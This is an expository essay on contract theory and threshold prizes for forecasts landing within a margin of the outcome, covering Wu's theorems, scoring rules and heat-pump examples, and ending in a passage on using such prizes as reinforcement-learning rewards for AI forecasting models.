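# Fixed prizes for close forecasts as a way to train AI systems to investigate

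## Paying a forecaster whose effort cannot be observed

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can pay another for work that the payer cannot observe. Forecasting is a difficult case because the client receives a number and cannot tell whether it came from a month of research or a guess. Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, studied a fixed prize for a forecast that lands within a set distance of the outcome, with nothing paid for a miss. The paper proved that for many common kinds of forecasting error, no other form of payment within the same budget buys a more precise forecast. Developers could in principle use the same prize as a reward when they train AI systems to research a question before answering it.

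### A consultant on a flat fee

Suppose a heat pump manufacturer hires a consultant to estimate next year's demand. The consultant can call distributors and go through order books, which costs $5,000 worth of time, or can glance at last year's figures and write down something plausible. Under a flat fee of $20,000, the consultant keeps $15,000 after careful work and the full $20,000 after a glance. A consultant who cares only about money and has no reputation to protect will glance. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the same argument about a gold mine employee whose employer observes the value of the find but not the digging. A fixed wage leads the employee to shirk, because the employee bears the burden of hard work and gains nothing from it.

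The manufacturer is the principal, who pays, and the consultant is the agent, who investigates and reports. Moral hazard is the problem that an agent may put in less effort when the principal cannot observe it. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, trace it to a mismatch in which the principal benefits from the work but the agent has to do it. Since the manufacturer cannot verify effort, the payment has to depend on things that both sides can check, which are the estimate and, a year later, the actual sales. Köhler (2004), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*, observed that it has to depend on both. The consultant could collect a payment based on the estimate alone just by naming whichever number paid the most, and could not influence a payment based on sales alone.

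That leaves payment for closeness, and to work out what closeness is worth one needs a description of what research buys. In Wu's model research produces a signal s, a noisy reading of the outcome θ:

s = θ + ε/λ

Here ε is a random error whose probability density is symmetric and highest at zero, and λ is the precision of the signal. A larger λ shrinks the error in the signal. If ε is standard normal, the signal has a standard deviation of 1/λ. The agent chooses λ and bears a cost c(λ). After seeing the signal, the agent holds a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the outcome given that signal. Wu assumes that neither side has any prior idea where the outcome lies, so the posterior is centred on the signal.

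Under limited liability, the principal may pay the agent zero but cannot fine it. The budget is the most the principal can pay for one forecast. Wu sets it to 1 and assumes that the principal has no use for unspent money, as with a grant that must be returned to the funder. Without a cap, the question would not make sense, because the principal could buy ever more effort by scaling up every payment.

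Suppose the errors in the heat pump forecast are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2,000 units after careful work and 4,000 after a quick look. The manufacturer replaces the flat fee with a threshold prize: $20,000 if the estimate falls within 2,000 units of actual sales, and nothing otherwise. That distance of 2,000 units is the margin. Careful work raises the consultant's chance of winning from about 38% to 68%, and the expected payment from roughly $7,700 to $13,700. The gain of $6,000 exceeds the $5,000 that the work costs, so the consultant makes the calls. Luck still plays a large part, and a careful consultant receives nothing almost one time in three.

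Giving partial credit for a near miss can discourage hard work. A survey by Dütting and colleagues illustrates this with a small example that involves effort but no forecast. An agent can idle, make a moderate effort or work hard, at a cost of 0, 1 or 2. Idling produces nothing. Moderate effort produces a result worth 1 or a result worth 7 with equal probability, while hard work produces them with probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6. If the principal pays 1 for the modest result and 3 for the good one, the agent prefers moderate effort and the principal clears 2 on average. If the principal pays only for the good result, still at 3, the agent does equally well from moderate effort and hard work. The survey makes the usual assumption that the agent settles ties in the principal's favour, so the agent works hard and the principal clears 3.5 on average. The modest result is three times as likely under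 moderate effort as under hard work, so paying for it rewards moderate effort more.

### Honest reports and costly research

The payment has to make the agent investigate and report what it found. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Buying Opinions*, include both requirements in their definition of a contract that works. A contract can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a manufacturer that offered a double prize for correctly predicting a boom might get thorough research followed by an exaggerated estimate.

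For forecasts in the form of probabilities, honesty on its own has an old solution. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. The best-known example builds on the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. Let x be 1 if a project succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let r be the reported probability of success. The score is (r − x)². A forecaster who believes that the chance of success is q expects a score of

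q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the term q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when r = q. With a belief of 0.75, the honest report has an expected score of 0.1875. Hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.21.

Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, discuss a quadratic payment of this kind, 100[1 − (r − x)²], for an analyst who assesses a project. An analyst who believes the project has a 0.75 chance of success would receive 81.25 on average by reporting that belief, or 75 for certain by reporting 0.5. Someone who cares only about the average payment would therefore report honestly, but a sufficiently risk-averse analyst would report 0.5.

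The same two numbers show why the rule is weak as a contract. Suppose the analyst starts with a belief of 0.5, and research would move it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. By symmetry, an analyst who does the research expects 81.25 in either case. An analyst who doesn't do it honestly reports 0.5 and receives 75. Research therefore adds only 6.25 out of a possible 100, and if it costs 10, the analyst won't do it.

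An analyst who skips the research and reports 0.5 is paid 75, while one who does the research and reports honestly earns 71.25 on average after costs. A principal who checked the incentives one at a time could easily miss this, because neither change is profitable alone. An analyst who has done the research gains nothing by lying about the result, and one who skips it but still reports 0.75 or 0.25 earns only 68.75 on average. Economists call the combination a double deviation, and a contract has to deter it as well as each separate lapse. Wu builds this requirement into the model by assigning each level of precision the payoff from the best report the agent could then make, truthful or not.

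Proper rules differ widely in how much they reward research. In another example, Liu and Saona examine a hit-or-miss rule, which pays the analyst the whole budget for placing the probability on the correct side of one half and nothing otherwise. With a budget of 100, the uninformed analyst expects 50 and the informed one 75. Research therefore raises the expected payment by 25, four times as much as under the quadratic rule, so the analyst will spend 10 on it. This ratio grows as the research becomes less conclusive. If research moves the belief from 0.5 by m in either direction, it adds 100m² to the expected payment under the quadratic rule and 100m under the hit-or-miss rule. For a shift of five percentage points, the gains are 0.25 and 5.

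The arithmetic agrees with more general results. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, showed that when payments are capped, the quadratic rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule for inducing effort. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, point out that any proper rule elicits an honest forecast once the agent has formed one, but the gain from gathering information, even if positive, may still be too small. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* treats strictly proper rules, under which the true belief is the only best report, as contracts because they reward expertise as well as honesty. The hit-or-miss rule is proper only in a weaker sense, since an analyst who believes 0.75 does equally well by reporting 0.6 or 0.9. The principal therefore gets more research but can rely only on the direction of the answer.

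### Osband's quadratic payment

Economists studied this problem in managers before they studied it in forecasters. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, asked how to motivate an executive to put effort into learning about possible projects and then to choose the best one. The executive and the firm do not always agree on which project is best, and this can lead to too much risky investment or too little. According to Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, the basic point of Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987) was that unverifiable planning distorts the decision that follows it, even if carrying out the decision takes no effort, because the result is also evidence of how well the agent planned. Szalay credits Demski and Sappington with asking how a contract changes when it must secure truthful reports as well as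 research.

*Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) introduced an agent who forecasts the mean of an uncertain quantity and can refine the forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision. The principal can verify neither the cost nor the precision, and wants to minimise the sum of the expected loss from planning on a wrong forecast and the expected payment to the agent. Osband measures precision as the inverse of the variance, while Wu uses the inverse of the standard deviation. The careful consultant, with half the standard deviation of the careless one, has twice the precision on Wu's scale and four times the precision on Osband's. Osband's scale suits an agent who gathers independent observations of equal quality, because doubling the number of observations halves the variance of their average.

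The optimal payment in Osband's setting, as Wu summarises it, has a term in the squared error of the report and a term linear in the error of an initial belief, with three parameters in all. The squared term does the work that matters here, and a simplified version with that term alone shows how. Let the agent receive A − B(θ − a)², where a is the report and A and B are constants. The report with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the agent's belief, so honesty is optimal. The expected squared error is then the variance, or 1/h if h stands for precision in Osband's sense. With a cost of k per unit, the agent chooses h to maximise

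A − B/h − kh

and settles on h = √(B/k). Raising B, the penalty on squared error, buys precision at a diminishing rate: four times the penalty for twice the precision. If B equals the principal's own loss per unit of squared error, the agent bears the whole consequence of a bad forecast and investigates exactly as much as the two of them would jointly want. Köhler describes this arrangement as selling the project to the agent, and adds that a principal who does not know the agent's costs will sell only a fraction of it, so as not to leave too much profit with an agent who works cheaply.

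Selling the project requires an agent who can pay when things go badly, as Osband's agent can. Suppose the heat-pump consultant receives $20,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error, with the error in thousands of units. Careful work reduces the expected deduction from $16,000 to $4,000, a gain of $12,000, which is twice the gain under the threshold prize. But an error of 5,000 units would leave the consultant owing the manufacturer $5,000, which limited liability forbids. If the manufacturer replaces every negative payment with zero, the gain from careful work drops to about $5,600. That is slightly less than under the threshold prize, and the manufacturer's expected bill is higher, at about $16,200 against $13,700. So much of the incentive from the quadratic payment in this example comes from the fines. Its optimality in Osband's paper also depends on extra restrictions on the payment,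 as Li and colleagues point out. That result is not evidence that squared error remains the best basis for payment when the principal has a hard budget and cannot fine.

### From a contract to a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks with a numerical reward and adjusting the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Each sampled attempt is called a rollout. On a forecasting task, a rollout might contain a series of web searches, some calculations and a final estimate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples several rollouts on the same task and rewards each one relative to the others, in the simplest account by subtracting the group's average reward. Rollouts above the average become more likely and those below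 it less likely. If all rollouts receive the same reward, none becomes more or less likely, so an equal reward resembles the flat fee in that respect.

A developer who wants a model to investigate before it forecasts has roughly the same problem as the manufacturer. The developer can count the searches in a rollout, but cannot tell from the count whether the model investigated thoroughly or padded its work. It is much easier to score the final estimate against the outcome. Economists have begun to treat AI systems as agents in the contractual sense. Dütting and colleagues, for example, discuss paying for an AI marketing agent by results, instead of per unit of text or by subscription as is done today. Training applies the same idea differently, because the reward changes the model instead of paying it. A threshold prize would give a reward of 1 for an estimate inside the margin and 0 for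 any other. It is unclear whether such a prize could replace the contract in training and lead the model both to investigate and to report what it found. Wu's proof concerns an agent who knows the payment rule and weighs the payment against the cost of precision, and it is not obvious what that cost would be for a model in training.

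## When a fixed prize buys the most precision

Wu compares the threshold prize with every other payment rule within the budget, including partial credit for near misses, bonuses for high guesses, and rules too unusual for a real contract. Whether the threshold prize always does at least as well as the others depends on one property of the forecasting errors.

### The principal's problem

The principal commits to a payment rule t, which the agent turns down if no level of precision would repay its cost. An agent who accepts privately chooses a precision λ, sees the signal and reports a number a. Once both sides know the outcome θ, the principal pays t(θ − a), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the error θ − a.

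The model places almost no restrictions on the cost of precision. The cost can jump, for example when a better forecast requires a database subscription, and it can stay flat over a range and then climb steeply. The principal wants the highest λ that any payment rule can induce and an honest report of the signal.

Precision is a proxy for how useful the forecast will be to the principal. For some error distributions, it is a reliable one. When errors are normal, an imprecise signal is equivalent to a precise one with extra noise added, so the precise one is at least as useful for any decision. Wu notes that the same is true of the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and of the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still. For some other distributions, the more precise signal is guaranteed to be at least as useful only for decisions in which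 a higher outcome calls for a higher action.

Under the uniform prior, a manufacturer can do as well by paying on the error alone as by paying more for correctly predicting a boom than for correctly predicting an ordinary year. If we take any rule that depends on the report and the outcome separately, and average it over all the signals the agent might receive, we get a rule based on the error alone. The new rule gives the agent the same expected payment as the old one at the precision it had chosen, and no more than the old one at any other precision, so the agent has no reason to change its choice. The averaging works because a uniform prior gives every part of the number line equal weight. Such a prior is not a true probability distribution when the line is infinite, so Wu repeats the argument for outcomes on a circle, such as the time of day, where it is one.

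### Elasticity and the theorem

Let φ be the density of the standardised error ε. Its elasticity at x > 0 is the percentage fall in the density for a one per cent increase in the size of the error:

η(x) = −xφ′(x)/φ(x)

The standard normal density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so φ′(x)/φ(x) = −x and η(x) = x². The Laplace density is proportional to exp(−x) for positive x, so φ′(x)/φ(x) = −1 and η(x) = x. At x = 2, increasing the error by 1% lowers its density by about 4% under the normal distribution and about 2% under the Laplace.

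Elasticity determines which errors become more common as a forecaster improves. At precision λ, an error of size x has density λφ(λx). If λ rises by 1%, the factor in front adds 1% to this density and φ(λx) loses η(λx)%, so the net change is (1 − η(λx))%. Errors therefore become more common where the elasticity is below 1 and rarer where it is above 1. For normal errors, the elasticity equals 1 at one standard deviation. Paying for errors smaller than this encourages precision, while paying for larger ones discourages it, although the principal may still need to do so to get the agent to accept the contract.

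Wu's Theorem 1 says that, for a given symmetric and single-peaked density φ, the following two statements are equivalent:

- For every cost function, some threshold prize is optimal.
- The larger of η(x) and 1, written max(η(x), 1), never decreases as x increases.

Once the elasticity has risen above 1, it must never fall, a condition Wu calls increasing elasticity above 1. If the condition fails, there is always an increasing, convex and smooth cost function for which the threshold prize is not optimal. "Optimal" means that the prize induces the highest precision any admissible payment could and also makes the honest report a best report. The width of the best margin depends on the cost function, but the prize remains all-or-nothing.

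The normal, Laplace, logistic and triangular distributions all pass the test. A uniform error also passes, because its elasticity is zero inside its range and, by convention, infinite outside it. Heavy-tailed distributions can pass too, such as the Cauchy, whose elasticity η(x) = 2x²/(1 + x²) keeps increasing towards 2 as x grows.

Under the theorem, some other rule may do as well as the best threshold prize. That prize is the only solution if the elasticity strictly increases after it crosses 1, the cost function is smooth, and the best attainable precision is positive and finite.

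### Small errors as evidence of research

The condition relaxes an older one, the monotone likelihood ratio property, which Milgrom (1981) defined in *Good News and Bad News* to say when one observation is better news than another. Applied to work, the property concerns how many times as likely a result is under high effort as under low effort. It holds if this ratio rises with the result for every pair of effort levels, so that a higher profit is always stronger evidence of effort.

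Milgrom also gives an example in which the property fails. Profit is effort, which ranges from 0 to 0.9, plus luck, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A profit of 1 can come only from an idle agent who was lucky, while a profit of 0.1 can come only from an unlucky agent who put in an effort of 0.1. A sensible contract may therefore pay less for the larger profit.

In forecasting, a small error corresponds to a high profit. Wu shows that a rise in precision makes a smaller error more likely relative to a larger one exactly when the elasticity is at least as high at the larger error. The monotone likelihood ratio property is therefore equivalent to the elasticity never decreasing as the error grows. Theorem 1 is less demanding because it allows the elasticity to rise and fall as long as it stays below 1.

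Suppose, for example, that one forecast in five has a normal error with standard deviation 1, the rest have normal errors with standard deviation 4, and research shrinks all the errors by the same proportion. The elasticity of the combined errors rises to about 0.75 near x = 1.9, dips to 0.67 near x = 2.75, and then rises steadily, passing 1 at about x = 4. The dip violates the likelihood ratio property, but a threshold prize is still optimal for every cost function.

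The dip does no harm because paying for any error with an elasticity below 1 encourages precision. The principal will want to pay for all of these errors in full, so their order does not matter. Order does matter for errors with an elasticity above 1, because paying for them weakens the incentive and the principal does so only to get the agent to accept. The principal should then start with the errors that weaken the incentive least, which are those with the lowest elasticity. If the elasticity is rising there, those errors lie next to the ones already paid for, and the paid errors form a single interval around zero.

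### Replacing a graded payment with a prize

The proof shows that for any payment rule, some threshold prize induces at least as much precision. For example, suppose errors are normal and the principal uses a graded payment of exp(−e²/2), where e is the error. This pays 1 for an exact forecast, 0.61 for an error of 1 and 0.14 for an error of 2. At precision λ, the agent's expected payment is λ/√(1 + λ²), which is 0.707 when λ = 1.

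Suppose the agent has chosen λ = 1 under this rule. A threshold prize that pays the same on average at that precision must have a hit probability of 0.707, which requires a margin of about 1.05. The two payments compare as follows.

| Precision | Expected graded payment | Expected threshold prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.401 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.965 |

On average, the prize gives less reward than the graded rule at low precision and more at high precision. It gives more than the graded rule for errors inside the margin, where it gives the maximum, and less for errors outside, where it gives nothing. These gains and losses balance at λ = 1. When precision rises from there, small errors become more likely relative to large ones, so the gains outweigh the losses. The reverse happens when precision falls.

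The prize pays the same as the graded rule at λ = 1 and less at every lower precision. An agent who preferred λ = 1 to every lower precision under the graded rule therefore still prefers it under the prize, and so chooses a precision of at least 1. For instance, if precision costs 0.354 per unit, the agent chooses λ = 1 under the graded rule and λ = 1.25 under the prize.

This argument compares levels of precision directly, without taking a derivative of the agent's payoff as much of contract theory does. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis, 2022) explains that economists usually require only that a small change in effort bring the agent no gain, rather than that the agent's choice be the best available. This shortcut is safe if the agent's payoff is smooth and has a single peak. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) found that it frequently fails when the agent has poor alternatives to the contract,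 as happens when the principal designs the contract to keep as much of the gain as possible. The agent in Wu's model has an outside option worth zero, so a proof that used the shortcut would have risked failing. Comparing levels directly also lets the theorem cover costs that jump.

The full proof also has to handle rules that, unlike the graded one, give the agent a reason to report something other than its best estimate, for instance by paying more for an overestimate than for an underestimate of the same size. Under a uniform prior, the agent adjusts every report by the same amount, so the proof shifts the rule by that amount to make the honest report optimal at the chosen precision. It then makes the rule symmetric by averaging it with its mirror image. This leaves an honest agent's expected payment unchanged because its errors are symmetric.

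Next, the proof raises the payment to 1 for all errors whose elasticity is below 1 at the chosen precision, which can only strengthen the incentive, as explained above. It then replaces the remaining payments with a matched threshold prize, as in the example. This last comparison uses the assumption that elasticity never falls once it is above 1. Wu assumes in these intermediate steps that the agent must report honestly, but the final prize makes that assumption unnecessary. An interval of fixed width is most likely to contain the outcome when it is centred on the peak of the agent's belief, so the agent reports that peak whatever precision it has chosen. This also rules out the double deviation, because an agent who skimps on research gains nothing by misreporting as well.

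### When a near miss is the worse sign

In Wu's counterexample, the density of the error size x is flat up to a small value, proportional to exp(1/x) from there to x = 1, and zero beyond that. Along the curved part, the elasticity is 1/x, which falls as errors grow.

In one example, the flat part ends at 0.2, and a threshold prize with a margin of 0.5 induces a precision of 1. The agent's costs are such that it just breaks even at that precision and would lose money at any other. The agent would refuse the contract if the margin were narrower, and would accept it but do less research if the margin were wider, because the elasticity at the edge of the margin is above 1. So no other threshold prize induces a precision higher than 1.

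Moving the reward from a narrow band of errors around 0.3 to an equally likely band around 0.8 leaves the agent's expected payment unchanged at a precision of 1. The density is about eight times lower around 0.8, so the outer band must be about eight times as wide. But the elasticity is 3.3 at the inner band and 1.25 at the outer one, so a 1% increase in precision lowers the probability of the inner band by about 2.3% and that of the outer band by only 0.25%. At a higher precision, the agent therefore earns slightly more than it would have before the reward was moved, so it does more research. Wu shows that the agent still reports honestly if the bands are narrow enough.

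The new contract pays for some errors of 0.8 but not for some errors of 0.3. This counterintuitive rule works because extra research removes errors of 0.3 faster than errors of 0.8, so the smaller error is stronger evidence of too little research.

The condition also fails for a more common error pattern than exp(1/x). Suppose a forecaster misreads one question in ten. Their error is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 when they understand the question and 10 when they misread it. The elasticity rises to about 5 at x = 2.7, falls to about a quarter near x = 5 and does not return to 1 until x = 10. By Theorem 1, there is a smooth, convex cost function for which no threshold prize is optimal.

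How much this matters depends on why the margin is as wide as it is. No rule can achieve more than the sum of all the positive incentives that payments could provide. For these errors, that ceiling is only about 4% above the marginal incentive from the best threshold prize, provided the agent would accept that prize. The prize may fall further below the ceiling if the principal has to widen the margin to get the agent to accept, because it then pays for errors between 1 and 3, which better research quickly eliminates.

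### Several quantities at once

The theorem extends to a forecast of n quantities, where the principal pays the prize if the report lands within a Euclidean distance d of the outcome. The elasticity must then never fall once it has risen above n, rather than above 1. The threshold is n because a one per cent increase in precision raises the density at the centre by n per cent and changes the density at a distance x by n − η(λx) per cent. Normal errors still have an elasticity of x², which rises with x, so they satisfy the condition in any number of dimensions.

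The extension requires a strong assumption, that the density of the errors depends only on their distance from zero. A manufacturer with one large region and three small ones would have to divide each region's forecast error by its typical size before measuring distance. Even then, the extension applies only if research reduces all four errors in the same proportion, so it doesn't cover a consultant who can study the large region and neglect the others.

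### Outcomes with a known base rate

Wu also replaces the uniform prior with a normal one of precision λ₀, meaning that its standard deviation is 1/λ₀. After seeing a signal of precision λ, the agent holds a normal posterior with precision √(λ₀² + λ²). The principal now wants the agent to report the posterior mean, which is a weighted average of the prior mean and the signal, with weight λ²/(λ₀² + λ²) on the signal. A threshold prize is again optimal for every cost function, because the prior acts like precision the agent gets at no cost, and the theorem already allows any pattern of costs.

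However, the result is narrower than the original theorem. Payments based only on the error are as good as any others under the uniform prior, but under a normal prior the principal can do better by also rewarding the agent for departing from the base rate in the right direction.

Suppose the heat pump manufacturer's past sales give everyone a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 4,000 units. The consultant can obtain a signal whose error has the same standard deviation, and the prize is $20,000. The incentive to do research is strongest when the margin is about 3,330 units. At that margin, a consultant who reports the base rate without doing research wins 59% of the time. Research raises the chance to 76%, which adds about $3,300 to the expected prize.

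Suppose the manufacturer instead pays the $20,000 if sales fall on the same side of the base rate as the estimate. A consultant who does no research wins half the time and one who does wins three times in four, so research raises the expected payment by $5,000. If research costs $4,000, this rule makes it worthwhile for the consultant and no threshold prize does. An honest estimate is still one of the consultant's best reports, but any other number on the same side pays equally well. The manufacturer therefore relies only on the direction of the answer, as under the hit-or-miss rule of Liu and Saona. Wu's result for the normal prior thus holds among payments based on the error, and the case for threshold prizes is strongest when the parties know little about the outcome in advance.

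### Budgets, savings and risk

The prize covers an interval because payments are capped. When payments have no upper limit, the usual solution, as Georgiadis describes it, is to attach large payments to outcomes that are informative but rare. For a forecaster, the most informative outcome is an almost exact hit. In the original heat pump example, a margin of 2,000 units and a prize of $20,000 made careful work worth $6,000 to the consultant. If the manufacturer reduced the margin to 20 units and raised the prize to about $1.7 million, the expected payment for careful work would be the same, but careful work would be worth $6,800. Narrowing the margin further adds very little incentive and requires an ever larger prize.

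With a hard cap, the manufacturer cannot concentrate the reward this way and has to spread it over a range of errors. Limits on pay have a similar effect in other contracts. Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels showed in *Moral hazard with bounded payments* (2008) that a principal who wants a given effort at the lowest cost will pay exactly the limit over some range of outcomes, provided the limits make the principal worse off. Outside that range, the payment in their contract can still vary with the result, whereas Wu's model has no intermediate payments.

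They disappear partly because the principal does not value savings. A manufacturer that could keep the unspent part of the budget might accept a little less precision for a much smaller expected payment. With that objective, threshold prizes are optimal under a related but separate condition on the errors.

The absence of savings is also why the theorem holds for any attitude to risk. Let u(t) be the agent's utility from a payment t, scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. A risk-averse agent who faces the rule t behaves like a risk-neutral agent who faces the rule u(t), which also lies between 0 and 1. Every rule available for one agent therefore has a counterpart for the other. A threshold prize pays only 0 or 1, so it is its own counterpart and induces the same precision from both agents.

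A graded payment does not have this property. If u(t) is the square root of t, half the budget gives the agent 71% of the utility of the whole budget, so partial credit is more attractive than intended. The risk-averse analyst in Liu and Saona's example hedged for a related reason, since a report of 0.5 guaranteed a payment. A threshold prize offers no guaranteed payment, so the agent can only maximise its chance of winning.

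In the standard theory, risk aversion affects the contract because the principal has to compensate the agent for a volatile income. Georgiadis describes the resulting contract as a trade-off between incentives and insurance. Wu's principal gains nothing from insuring the agent, because it places no value on the money it would save. Once the principal values savings, the agent's attitude to risk affects how much the principal has to pay, and Wu has to assume a risk-neutral agent.

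### Errors that research can only shrink

The theorem assumes that overestimates and underestimates of a given size are equally likely. This is rarely true of forecasts of epidemic deaths or storm losses, because the worst cases lie far above the typical one. A skewed belief changes which report gives the best chance of winning.

The model also assumes that research can change the width of the error distribution but not its shape. A consultant who learns to check the definition of "sales" before starting may make fewer large errors without making ordinary forecasts more precise. A threshold prize could still reward that improvement, but because it isn't a change in λ, Theorem 1 doesn't show that such a prize would be the best reward.

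Finally, the agent chooses its precision once, before it learns anything, and every signal leaves it equally confident. Most research is different. Georgiadis describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for meeting a quota and can check progress every morning. The salesperson stops working after meeting the quota, or when they no longer expect to meet it. A forecaster who can monitor its own uncertainty is similarly tempted to stop. With a margin of 1 and normal beliefs, halving a standard deviation of 1.5 raises the hit probability by 32 percentage points, but halving one of 10 raises it by only 8 points, and halving one of 0.4 by about 1. The prize therefore rewards further work most on questions of middling difficulty, and a forecaster who discovers early that a question is very hard or very easy has little reason to continue.

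## How close the forecast must land

The margin determines which questions are worth researching further, and the principal has to set it in advance. This was easy in the original heat pump example. The consultant could only work carefully or glance, and any margin between roughly 1,500 and 4,300 units would have made careful work worth its $5,000 cost. The choice is harder when the consultant can pick any level of precision, because each margin then leads to a different level. Theorem 2 in Wu shows how to find the margin that leads to the highest precision.

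### The turning point

Under a threshold prize with margin d, an agent with precision λ wins with probability

E(λ; d) = 2Φ(λd) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standardised error. A small increase in precision raises this probability at the rate 2dφ(λd). That rate is the marginal incentive, and the agent keeps investigating until it falls to the marginal cost of precision.

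Widening the margin extends the prize to the errors at its edge. Higher precision makes these errors more common if their elasticity is below 1 and rarer if it is above 1, so paying for them can push the marginal incentive either way. Wu's Lemma 2 gives the size of the effect:

∂²E/∂λ∂d = 2φ(λd)[1 − η(λd)]

Widening the margin strengthens the incentive when the elasticity η(λd) is below 1 and weakens it when η(λd) is above 1. For normal errors, η(λd) = (λd)², so the incentive is strongest at λd = 1. The margin then equals one standard deviation of the agent's error, and the forecast has a 68.3% chance of landing within it.

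The turning point differs for other error distributions. The hit probability at that point is 63% for Laplace errors, 50% for Cauchy errors and 100% for uniform errors. With uniform errors, the elasticity stays at zero until the largest possible error, so the margin should cover the whole range, and an agent who does the required research is certain to win. With n quantities, the turning point is where the elasticity reaches n, which for normal errors means a margin of √n standard deviations. A manufacturer that asks for forecasts in four regions, with equally large errors in each, should therefore allow a combined error of two standard deviations. The consultant will be within that margin 59% of the time.

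### A worked example

The numbers in this example do not come from Wu's paper. They come from solving its model for one simple case, in which errors are normal, the prize is 1 and each unit of precision costs the agent 0.1. The agent chooses λ to maximise

2Φ(λd) − 1 − 0.1λ

For heat pumps, if one unit of distance is 10,000 pumps and the prize is $20,000, a unit of precision costs $2,000. Reducing the standard deviation from 4,000 pumps to 2,000 means raising λ from 2.5 to 5, which costs an extra $5,000, as in the original example.

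| Margin d | Chosen precision λ | Hit probability | Expected prize minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 4.00 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 0.207 | 4.84 | 68% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 3.81 | 87% | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | 2.04 | 96% | 0.75 |

The best margin is about 0.207, or 2,070 heat pumps, and gives an error with the same standard deviation. By Theorem 1, no other payment within the budget could do better.

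At a margin of 0.12, the agent does no investigating. The hit probability rises fastest when precision is close to zero, at a rate of 2dφ(0), or about 0.8d, where d is the margin. If d is below 0.125, even this first gain is worth less than the cost of 0.1 per unit of precision, and later gains are smaller still. Precision also falls steeply as the margin narrows, from 4.00 at a margin of 0.15 to 2.08 at 0.13 and zero at 0.125.

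A principal who doesn't know the agent's costs should therefore set the margin too wide rather than too narrow. At half the best margin the agent does no research, while at double the best margin it still reaches a precision of 3.74. The collapse at the narrower margin depends on the assumption that every unit of precision costs the same. Suppose instead that the cost rises with λ², as it does when the agent gathers independent observations at a constant price, and that the best prize again yields a precision of 4.84. A margin of 0.12 would then still yield 4.10.

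### Fixed costs and refusal

At the best margin the agent expects to gain 0.20 more than it spends. The principal cannot recover this surplus by narrowing the margin, because that would also reduce precision. The surplus matters if the agent has to buy something before it can start, such as a licence for a sales database. A licence that costs 0.1 changes neither the best margin nor the precision, because it leaves the marginal incentive the same.

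If the licence costs 0.3, its cost exceeds the surplus and the agent would refuse the contract. To get the agent to accept, the principal has to widen the margin to about 0.255. The hit probability then rises to 77%, the surplus disappears and precision falls to 4.67. If the licence costs 0.5, the margin must be about 0.41 and precision falls to 3.76.

Theorem 2 covers both situations. Let d̄ be the narrowest margin the agent would accept, λ(d) the precision it chooses under margin d, and η⁻¹(1) the turning point. If the distribution of errors satisfies the condition of Theorem 1, the following margin is optimal:

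d* = min{d ≥ d̄ : λ(d)d ≥ η⁻¹(1)}

The principal starts from the narrowest acceptable margin. If the agent's choice there is already at or beyond the turning point, widening the margin would reduce precision, so the principal stops and the agent just breaks even. Otherwise, the principal widens the margin until λ(d)d reaches the turning point, and the agent keeps some surplus.

### The advantage over partial credit

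Theorem 1 guarantees that no smooth reward beats the best threshold prize, but it does not say by how much the prize wins. A family of rewards from *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025), which trains language models to forecast how long disruptions last, is convenient for measuring this. For an absolute error e below a tolerance δ, the reward is

1 − (e/δ)^α

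and beyond the tolerance it is zero. With α = 1 the credit falls in a straight line, and with α = 2 it is a quadratic score cut off at zero. As α grows, the reward approaches a threshold prize. The bell-shaped reward exp(−e²/2w²), which never quite reaches zero, is another natural candidate.

The next table applies these rewards to the worked example, with the same cap of 1 and cost of 0.1λ. Each reward has the width that produces the most precision.

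| Reward | Best width | Precision | Standard deviation of error, in heat pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (α = 1) | δ = 0.44 | 3.60 | 2,780 |
| Bell-shaped | w = 0.18 | 3.85 | 2,600 |
| Truncated quadratic (α = 2) | δ = 0.32 | 4.28 | 2,340 |
| Steeper curve (α = 4) | δ = 0.26 | 4.64 | 2,160 |
| Threshold prize | d = 0.207 | 4.84 | 2,070 |

The prize leads to 13% more precision than the truncated quadratic and 26% more than the bell-shaped reward. The typical error is 12% smaller than under the quadratic and 20% smaller than under the bell. This advantage is modest and depends on how costs rise. If the cost is proportional to λ², the prize's lead in precision shrinks to about 6% over the quadratic and 12% over the bell, because each further improvement is harder to achieve.

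A badly chosen width can reduce precision more than a badly chosen shape. At a common width of 0.207, the threshold prize produces a precision of 4.84 and the truncated quadratic only 2.73. At 0.32 they tie at 4.28, and at 0.4 the quadratic is ahead, with 4.14 against 3.81. If an experiment compared the two rewards at a single width, either reward could come out ahead, depending on the width. A fair test of Wu's result would require tuning the width of each reward separately.

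### A fixed margin and an improving forecaster

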